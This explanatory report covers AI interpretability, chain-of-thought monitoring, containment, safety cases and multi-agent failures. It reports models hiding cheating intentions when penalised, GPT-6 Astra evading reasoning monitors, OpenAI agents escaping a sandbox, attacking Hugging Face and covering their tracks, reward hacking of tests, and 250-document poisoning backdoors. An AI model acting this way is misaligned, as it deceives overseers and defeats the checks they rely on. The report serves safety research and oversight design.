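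The most persuasive example of the lens's value is one where it revealed something that a reader could easily miss. In a transcript Nanda read, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection" in Claude's activity on some search results. From a first reading of the text alone, he would not have suspected that the model took those results for an attack. He was less impressed when the lens detected a model with broadly harmful tendencies, because he expects a simple probe to find those too.

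### When AI systems do the interpreting

If researchers applied the lens at 25 layers to a long agent run of 200,000 tokens, they would get five million lists of words, too many for anyone to read. If one list in 10,000 looked suspicious by chance, there would be 500 false alarms. This is the practical reason for DARPA's interest in automation, but an AI interpreter also needs checking.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an interpretability agent on six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Most of the components were attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the best-known task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model has to complete it with "Mary". The agent, built on Claude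 Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and a list of the components involved. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised its account, using 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to those published by human researchers.

The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results once and wrote its answer. The comparison covered only the final descriptions, so it didn't measure work the simpler system could not do, such as writing new sentences to test whether an attention head responded to names or to grammar.

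The published answers also had problems. Researchers had labelled one component in a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the analyses. It listed the components of the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles without running any experiments. To test whether it was relying on memory, the team mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Claude's accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so it must have used the results to some extent. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that Claude was remembering the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite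 the noise.

As an alternative to human answers, Haklay and colleagues propose swapping the weights of two attention heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. The team used these changes as distances to score how well each grouping put similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In five tasks, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The method needs no expert answers, so a model cannot pass by reciting them. However, it tests only whether heads belong together, so a correct group could still have a false description.

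This is directly relevant to DARPA's challenge about AI-made science, because an agent that explains a circuit is making a scientific claim that perhaps nobody can yet verify. The weight swap is one check that depends on the model being studied rather than on an expert's opinion of it.

### Complete understanding or useful tools?

Some researchers want a complete account of the mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour. DARPA's aim of a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior" comes close to this. The argument for a complete account is that a partial tool cannot rule out mechanisms it does not detect. If the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activity, a harmful mechanism might lie in the rest, and a developer has to know what the rest does to claim that the model has no such mechanism.

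Some evidence suggests that detailed explanations are possible. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where it appeared. But this is one short calculation, and the six circuits that Haklay and colleagues used came from models far smaller than today's leading ones. Each circuit covered a single narrow task, and at least one of the published labels was doubtful.

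Nanda argues that partial tools should be judged by whether they help. He expects the Jacobian lens to be useful after a model has done something strange, when investigators need ideas about the cause. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, but says that almost all existing interpretability methods have the same faults. Investigators would therefore use the lens to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

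One experiment supports the practical view. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask it to reflect. They tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had planted a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. The researchers could therefore use the lens to find most of what had changed without understanding the whole model. On a second test of honesty, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

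The two positions suit different purposes. A tool that suggests the right cause of a known failure half the time can save weeks of investigation. The same tool is of little use for certifying that a model has no hidden aims, and complete explanations of large models are still far off. UK AISI's question about a universal lying mechanism may offer a middle course. Nobody has shown that such a mechanism exists, but if researchers could prove that a model cannot deceive without using it, they could monitor that mechanism and leave most of the model unexplained.

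Schmidt Sciences asks when changing a model's internals works better than training it on its behaviour. This is a fair test of both approaches because it compares the practical value of an explanation with that of an ordinary alternative.

### Can people trust a model's written reasoning?

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is far easier to read than internal activity. There is also reason to expect it to be informative, because a model can do only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers. It can do more by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, so on hard problems the model does part of its computation through the text.

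The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI study from March 2025 in which GPT-4o read another model's reasoning during training. The other model often wrote that it planned to cheat on a programming task, and monitoring worked better when GPT-4o could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. As with training a model not to mention tests, the developer loses a warning sign without fixing the behaviour.

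Written reasoning has since helped in a real investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside analysis of the attack, said the analysis would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

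A model's chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if it contains enough for a monitor to catch misbehaviour. It can leave out most of the computation and still be monitorable, provided it includes any plan to cheat. It can also be detailed and convincing but unfaithful.

Gurnee and colleagues got Sonnet 4.5 to give unfaithful explanations. They asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer for it, selecting the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model argued for that option. The researchers had made the choice, so the model's argument cannot have been the reason for it. Immediately after the choice, the lens showed the word "BUT". The text was an answer rather than a chain of thought, but a model could justify an early guess in its reasoning in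 the same way. Researchers can check for this by changing a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research taught the o3 model to consider rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that these findings depend on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning.

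That became harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the system card, the safety report published with the model, disclosed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI also used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could alter their own reasoning on request. The results below, for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

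| Model | Followed instructions to alter its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the model's reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to tools.

These results mainly show what Astra can do, because, according to OpenAI, the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra could not yet consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems, which fits the idea that hard problems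 force a model to write down its steps.

Still, models are getting better at evading monitoring. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded it better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors that work only while models can't evade them therefore need frequent retesting.

Changes in how developers build models could also make written reasoning less useful. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass activity through the same layers several times, so a model can take more steps before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

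Reading a model's internal activity might then reveal some of what the text no longer shows, and OpenAI is investigating this. But the internal activity could become harder to interpret at the same time as the text. UK AISI points out that researchers usually work out what a feature means by seeing which tokens activate it, and it is unclear whether this would work for a model that reasons mostly without tokens. Nanda similarly worries that the Jacobian lens could fail, because long training in wordless reasoning could leave the model with internal concepts that no longer correspond to words.

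### Explaining a long run of actions

Explaining one output usually means studying one input and one pass through the model. An agent's actions also depend on files it wrote hours earlier, on what its tools returned, and on changes it made to its surroundings. Suppose the shop's coder deletes the price check at step 180 of a 200-step run. A probe at step 180 might show that the coder represented the check as unnecessary, but the cause could be a note it saved at step 12.

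If the harness saved a copy of the code, the agent's memory and the conversation after every step, a researcher could restart the run from different points, say 20 times from each of four, and see how often the deletion happens again. She would not need access to the model's internals.

| Restart after step | Runs that delete the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 11 | 1 of 20 |
| 12 | 16 of 20 |
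| 179 | 20 of 20 |

Something at step 12 made the deletion much more likely. At that step, the coder had noted that price checks slow the page down. With the note removed, 20 runs restarted from the same point produced 2 deletions. This tests for cause in the same way as activation patching, but it changes an agent's memory instead of a component's output.

By starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range, the researcher could find a single jump in the chance of deletion among 200 steps with about eight restart points, or 160 partial runs. This method fails if the chance rises gradually, because there may then be no decisive step. The explanation would be gradual drift, which DARPA lists among the causes that are hard to trace afterwards. The method also fails if the harness cannot restore the agent's surroundings. The researcher can reload old code, but she can't undo an email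 that a customer has read, so she would have to simulate the customer's replies.

DARPA also proposes behavioural "fingerprints", patterns of action that identify a common failure or connect it to a particular training process or component. If many past runs that ended in deleted checks began with a similar note, an investigator could look for such a note before running 160 restarts. A match would only suggest that the note was the cause, and she would still have to test this by changing the note. Another agent might also be the cause, and *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) discusses the Jacobian lens in connection with agents that collude.

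All of this depends on a complete and accurate record. Bensinger reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks in the Hugging Face attack. DARPA asks for records that others can verify. If an agent has access to its own computer, that means keeping the log where the agent can't edit it.

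## What would count as evidence that a system stays under control?

Tracing a deleted price check back to a note at step 12 helps the shop's owner only after the damage is done. Before he lets edits go live overnight, he needs evidence that the system will stay within the limits he has set. The evidence he needs depends on what he means by control.

### Three definitions and what they pay for

DARPA defines control broadly, including changes to the model itself as long as they help it reliably do what people intend. The AI Security Institute assumes that a model might work against its operators, so by its definition, evidence of control has to show that the model could not defeat the protections and cause an unacceptable outcome, even if it tried. Song and colleagues use a definition from engineering, in which control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. For example,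 a thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, regardless of why the temperature changed.

Song and colleagues do not claim that their definition is better than anyone else's. But the definition a funder uses can change which heading a project falls under, and therefore which funding it competes for.

| Project | DARPA | AI Security Institute | Song and colleagues |
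|---|---|---|---|
| Train the coder to ask when it is unsure | Control | Alignment | Development |
| Keep a signed record of every component | Control | Not in its control research | Control |
| Have a red team try to get card numbers past the limits | Control (evaluation) | Control | Development (verification) |
| Plan how a country responds to AI accidents | Not on its list | Societal resilience | Control |

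A team that teaches the coder to ask questions could therefore seek control funding from DARPA, which wants more than "external wrappers and brittle system-level guardrails". The AI Security Institute's control researchers would find this less useful, because a model that works against its operators could choose not to ask. They focus on protections outside the model, such as monitoring by other models and restrictions on what the model can access. DARPA's list also includes those protections, so its funding covers a wider range of work.

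### A model that knows when to ask

DARPA attributes many AI failures to one of two faults in what a model has learned. In goal misspecification, training rewards something other than what people wanted. If developers reward the coder for passing automatic tests, it may learn to pass tests instead of repairing bugs. In goal misgeneralisation, a behaviour that worked in training fails in a new situation. If repeated code was always a mistake in training, the coder might learn to remove it and later delete a safety check that the shop's programmers had repeated on purpose.

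DARPA's proposed remedy is a model that stops to ask. How sure it needs to be before it acts alone depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a programmer's answer costs £10 of her time and is always right. If the coder's chance of making a mistake is p and the mistake would cost L pounds, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > 10

The coder should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 10% for a layout error that costs £100, or above 1 in 5,000 for a payment error that costs £50,000.

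To test whether the coder asks about the right edits, the evaluator could give it 1,000 tasks on which it would make 50 bad edits if left alone. If it asked about 60 edits at random, about 3 of them would be bad. If 45 of the 60 were bad, its doubts would clearly help identify bad edits, and the 15 unnecessary questions would cost only £150. She would still want to know whether the five bad edits it missed were the expensive ones.

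The coder's estimates of its own error rate also have to be accurate, which is hardest to establish where mistakes do the most harm. A few hundred layout edits would be enough to check a 10% threshold. To show that the coder is wrong less than once in 5,000 payment edits it makes without asking, the evaluator would need about 15,000 such edits without an error, by the rule of three. Those results might stop applying when the shop rewrites its checkout. DARPA wants models to defer in such cases, when their goals, constraints or surroundings change. Until someone can demonstrate this, the owner would do better to require a person's approval for every payment edit, however confident the coder is.

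### Records of where the components came from

Provenance is a record of where each part of a system came from and how it has changed. DARPA wants this record to let officials verify exactly what is running and how an update has affected the risk. It suggests several techniques that provide different kinds of evidence.

Suppose the supplier of the shop's reviewer sends a new version. A cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file, shows the owner that he has the version the supplier released, but not that the version is any good. If the supplier's training process is reproducible, another team can repeat it and check that it yields the same model. In behavioural "diff testing", the owner runs the old and new reviewers on the same 1,000 edits and looks at the cases where they disagree. If there are 12, a programmer can read them all in an afternoon. If the new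 reviewer approved edits that deleted safety checks in nine of them, the owner has a good reason to keep the old one. The comparison covers only behaviour that those 1,000 edits bring out.

Provenance is harder to establish when AI systems help build other AI systems, because a flawed model may generate training data for a second model or grade its answers. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model so they can undo its effects.

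A model's training documents are even harder to vouch for, because there are so many. In a joint study by researchers from the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attacker to create a backdoor, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government. A model trained on them wrote gibberish whenever a particular word appeared.

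Anthropic said the study challenged the assumption that larger models take more poisoned data to corrupt. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, and that took 250 documents in a collection of a million, it would take 250,000 in a collection of a billion. If the attacker needed only a fixed number, 250 would be enough for both, and only one document in four million would be poisoned in the larger collection.

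ExecutiveGov writes that the finding applies to a model "of any size", but researchers can test only particular sizes. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, so the study does not show that 250 documents could train the shop's coder to write a subtle security flaw.

ExecutiveGov describes Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing sites associated with the network. Those citations don't prove that the network's content was in the chatbots' training data, because a chatbot can also find a page by searching the web.

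A provenance record is unlikely to reveal 250 bad documents before training, since each may come from an ordinary public website. It is more useful after training, because if someone discovers the documents, a developer with good records can list every model trained on them and every model trained on those models' output.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A limit is easier to check than a model's judgement. If the coder's account has no permission to read the card database, the owner can inspect the permissions and try to read the database from that account. He can't be as certain that there is no other route to the data. DARPA first asks for sandboxes "guaranteeing containment", but later in the same challenge it asks for the strongest possible evidence of security, balanced against speed.

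After the attack on Hugging Face showed how far containment can fall short, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now restricts each model's privileges, runs the model on a virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the real one), and disconnects the whole computer cluster from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually look for gaps in these layers. Their failure to find any is useful evidence that the layers work, although a later model might find gaps they missed.

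For low-risk actions, DARPA suggests statistical auditing, in which people check a sample. If the shop's programmers read a random 5% of layout edits, the chance that they see at least one of n bad edits is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Auditors would have a 90% chance of seeing a harmful edit only after the coder had made about 45 of them. An audit like this can reveal that a system repeatedly makes harmful edits, but it is a poor way to stop a single one.

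### Correction while the system runs

An agent can also cause harm without exceeding its permissions. The coder must be able to change the discount page, so the harness cannot prevent it from changing the page badly. DARPA therefore wants automatic ways to correct an agent as it works. The harness might replace the agent's instructions, adjust its internal activity or take away a tool.

Whether a correction comes in time depends on how fast the harm happens. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

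If one delay follows the other, about an hour could pass before anyone pauses the agent. A coding agent that finishes an edit every two minutes could make 30 more edits in that time. An hour may be soon enough for edits the owner can reverse, but it is far too late for a leaked card number. Actions that nobody can undo therefore need approval beforehand.

False alarms also slow down review. Suppose the coder makes 10,000 edits, of which 10 break a rule. A monitor that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 109 alerts. If each takes 15 minutes to check, the programmers need about 27 hours, and checking several that arrive together could easily take longer than a 30-minute target allows. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This protects against an absent or overloaded reviewer,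 but a false alarm that nobody acknowledges would also pause the run.

Stopping a system can cause problems too. Song and colleagues note that a system may run in many places at once, and that critical tasks such as driving must pass to a safe substitute when it shuts down. If the owner halts the shop's coder halfway through a change to the payment code, the checkout may not work until someone restores the previous version.

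The best evidence of timely correction would come from drills. The evaluator could plant harmless violations at random times, including at night, and record how long it takes to stop the agent and restore the shop. She should report the slowest responses as well as the average, because one slow response can be enough to allow serious harm. OpenAI's 30 minutes is a target, not a measurement of how long its staff take.

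### A safety case for the coding agent

None of these results alone shows that the owner can leave the system running overnight. A safety case brings them together as evidence for a claim, with an argument for why they support it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie that argument to a given context. For example, 300 tests without a failure are evidence, but they support a claim about overnight use only if there is good reason to think the tests resembled overnight use.

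Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why their systems are safe enough. The proposal did not cover companies that, like the shop, build products on those models, but the method works for them too.

The AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for a hypothetical agent inside an AI company that must not leak sensitive data. The sketch relies on a red team that tries to get data out. The owner could adapt it to make this claim:

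*If the coder tried to expose customers' card numbers while running overnight, it would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding before someone stopped it.*

Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that someone notices an attempt that fails. Suppose the owner shuts the system down for good after the first attempt anyone notices. The coder then gets another try only if an attempt fails and nobody notices, which has a chance of (1 − s)(1 − d). Adding the chances of success on the first try, the second, and so on gives

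chance of success = s + s(1 − s)(1 − d) + s[(1 − s)(1 − d)]² + … = s/(s + (1 − s)d)

If the red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the rule of three puts s below about 1%. With d at 50%, the overall chance of success is just under 2%. With d at 5%, it rises to about 17%. If nobody ever notices a failed attempt, the coder will eventually succeed. Detection therefore matters even when the limits are good, because it prevents repeated attempts.

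| What the owner has to show | Evidence he could collect | Evidence missing today |
|---|---|---|
| The red team attacked at least as well as the coder could | 300 failed attempts by several skilled testers | An agreed way to show that testers have drawn out a model's full ability |
| The limits work as well in the live shop as in the test | Signed software versions; permission checks after every update | Full records of how suppliers trained their models; proven forecasts from tests to real use |
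| Someone notices at least half of failed attempts and shuts the system down | Timed drills, by day and night | Detection rates for kinds of attempt that testers have not imagined |
| The 2% figure allows for errors in the estimates | Upper limits in place of averages | An agreed allowance for unknown routes |

The missing evidence in the top row weakens the case most. If the coder is a much better attacker than the red team, the true value of s could be far above 1%, and more attempts by the same red team would not reveal this. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, although one flaw in the permissions might let every attempt succeed.

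The case assumes the worst about the coder's aims. If the owner also had good evidence that the coder had at most a 1% chance of ever trying, he could multiply the two figures and put the overall risk below 0.02%. But evidence about a model's aims is even harder to get than evidence about its limits.

Song and colleagues want researchers to combine several control strategies and estimate the chance that they succeed together. Researchers can multiply the strategies' failure rates only if the failures are independent. Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would both miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. If they use the same model and make the same mistakes, together they still miss 10%.

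Nor can a safety case settle whether 2% is acceptable. The owner has to decide that, and his customers might disagree with him.

### OpenAI's proposal and the replies to it

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any run that trains their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It does not yet expect to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

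The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and block a model's progress if it recognises tests more often than a set limit. They would also keep agents' records in storage that nobody can overwrite. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and according to IT之家, each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

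These precautions are mostly sensible, but following them does not complete a safety case. A developer that has tried and failed to break out of its own sandbox still has to explain what that shows about the next model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that he did not know whether the proposal would be enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he added that the proposal would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI implemented real versions of everything in it. That condition matters because under the proposal a company's own managers would decide whether its safety case was good enough.

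By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and again before release to customers. It conceded that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's aims, and more on alignment once the model has wider access.

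The company also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives details of the work by Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
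- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. If Apollo finds no attempts to subvert safeguards inside the company, that is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected them. All four claims concern whether a model would make such attempts and whether anyone would notice, so OpenAI needs separate evidence that its limits would hold and that staff would act in time.

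Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz approves of the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

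InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set threshold of ability. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores. A company could therefore reach a threshold without outsiders being able to tell, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

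Common standards could fill some of these gaps. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could specify what a red team must do before a company may rely on its results. But if the same companies control the body, they will write both the safety cases and the rules for judging them.

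### Can a proof replace a test?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Such a proof can cover every case at once, whereas a red team might miss an attack that works, however many it tries. Song and colleagues say that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee if its assumptions hold.

Suppose the shop's owner specifies that no price may fall below zero, and the coder writes

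price = max(0, list price − discount)

The larger of zero and another number cannot be negative, so the code meets the specification for every possible order, which no amount of testing could establish. But code that subtracts the discount twice before taking the maximum, the bug the customer complained about, also meets the specification. The owner could add a rule that each discount applies only once, but only if he thinks of it.

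Song and colleagues describe several ways to get such guarantees for AI systems. Researchers could extract an algorithm a model has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that code correct. This suits some skills better than others, since a physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. Engineers could also build a large system from small parts they have already verified, starting with the hardware.

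In February 2026 DARPA began CLARA, a programme on combining verifiable components. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, explains that developers usually attach automated reasoning, which draws conclusions in logical steps, to a finished language model. DARPA thinks this provides weak assurance and wants researchers to integrate the two much more closely. In the shop, a neural network might read a customer's complaint while a logic program decided which discounts apply. The owner could check every step of the logic, but the network might still misread the complaint.

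Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. Its approach requires a mathematical model of the system's environment, a specification of what must not happen there, and a proof that the system's actions comply. Song and colleagues, with contributions from ARIA's David Dalrymple, say that such models could allow precise reasoning about a system's effects but remain difficult to build.

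The difficulty is how much a model of the world would have to include. To prove that the shop's system never harms a customer, the owner would need equations for how customers react to a page, when the payment provider fails and how a court would read consumer law. He would also have to define harm. Song and colleagues point out that people's preferences change, sometimes contradict each other and differ from person to person. They conclude that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

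They also cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control and communication). It holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. A simple checker therefore could not guarantee good results from a coder that may write any program. But the owner can simplify the coder's job. If the coder may only choose among ten approved page layouts, a small program can check every choice.

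Formal guarantees are therefore much more promising for the limits around a model than for the model's behaviour as a whole. The owner might prove that the coder's account cannot read the card database, assuming that the operating system enforces its rules and that nobody has copied card numbers into another file. He would have to check those assumptions by ordinary means. If a proof relied on 20 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all held would be about 82%. Even so, he could focus his testing on a short list of assumptions instead of an unlimited number of possible attacks.

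## Why do systems of many models fail when each model passes its tests?

Suppose the shop's evaluator tests the planner, the coder and the reviewer one at a time, and all three pass. The coder turns every clear plan she gives it into a correct edit. In use, however, the coder works from the planner's plans, including the bad ones, and the reviewer encounters faults that the evaluator didn't think to plant in its test. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), on the role of human judgement in autonomous AI systems, argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole, because interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component works as designed.

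### Errors that pass down a chain

If a job takes n steps and each succeeds with probability r, all of them succeed with probability rⁿ. At 99% reliability, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time, and fifty steps about 61%. To get fifty steps right 90% of the time, each would have to be about 99.8% reliable. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 1,400 runs of each step without a failure.

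The calculation assumes that every step has to succeed, that failures are independent, and that nobody repairs a mistake later. If the shop's automatic tests catch nine in ten mistakes and the coder corrects them, all fifty steps succeed about 95% of the time. But the evaluator may have measured the 99% reliability on tidy inputs. If each step is only 97% reliable on the previous step's actual output, the chance that all fifty succeed falls to 22%.

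*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a small experiment on how errors build up. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous one. After each rewrite, it answered ten factual questions that GPT-4 had written from the original article. About 96% of its answers were right at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and some of the styles encourage dropping details. Still, anyone who tested a single rewrite would have seen a small loss and probably accepted it.

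Uncertainty can also get lost as one model passes its work to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents in which the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In the shop, the planner might wrongly guess that the discount bug comes from the checkout page and state this as fact in its plan. The coder would then follow the plan and repair the wrong page.

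### Blind spots that models share

The owner might add reviewers to catch these errors. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses come from one cause that affects all three at once, such as a type of flaw that was rare in their training data. That cause makes all three miss 3% of faults. On the remaining 97%, each reviewer misses about 7.2% independently, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

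0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 3.04%

This is about thirty times the figure for independent reviewers, and hiring more of them barely helps.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if 30% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.00% |

The evaluator cannot learn from separate tests which column describes her system, because each reviewer catches 90% of faults in both. She has to give all three reviewers the same faults and count how many they all miss. Out of 1,000 faults, she would expect about one such miss if the reviewers' misses were independent and about 30 if they shared a cause to this extent.

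The 30% is an assumption, and the real share will depend on the models and the kind of fault. Hammond and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be substantial. Only a few companies can afford to build leading models, so many agents probably run on the same few models. The models' training data overlap, and developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. This argument is based on how companies build models and includes no estimate of how often models share errors. An owner who wants to rely on three reviewers would have to measure how much their errors overlap in his own system.

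The coder and the reviewer can also share blind spots. If both are built on the same model, the reviewer might catch 90% of the faults a programmer plants but far fewer of the coder's own, because whatever led the coder to write a flaw may also lead the reviewer to accept it.

Models that start with different opinions can lose them in discussion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another case, in which agents criticised one another's answers and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they show that the problem can happen but not how often.

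### Agents with the same goal

Hammond and colleagues divide failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. If the planner writes "discount: 5" to mean 5% and the coder reads it as £5, each has followed a sensible convention, but the customer gets the wrong price.

In a simulated driving experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without this training. Each model had learned a rule that works when everyone follows it, so testing either one under its own country's rules would not have revealed the problem. The researchers deliberately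 chose conflicting rules, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how often real agents clash.

Many clashes are more mundane, such as a model not writing its output in the form the next step needs. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of software for multi-agent systems, includes an analysis of AgentVerse, a system running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures were format errors of this kind, which kept the system from producing a final answer. AgentVerse was chosen because its results were unusual, but similar errors appeared in other systems.

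*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studied failed runs by teams of agents working on puzzles and shared tasks. The most common faults included moving a piece without confirming the layout with a partner (109 cases) and passing on incomplete information (78 cases). Four experts judged whether the agents had established a common understanding, but they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with the whole conversation to read, it is often hard to tell whether two agents misunderstood each other.

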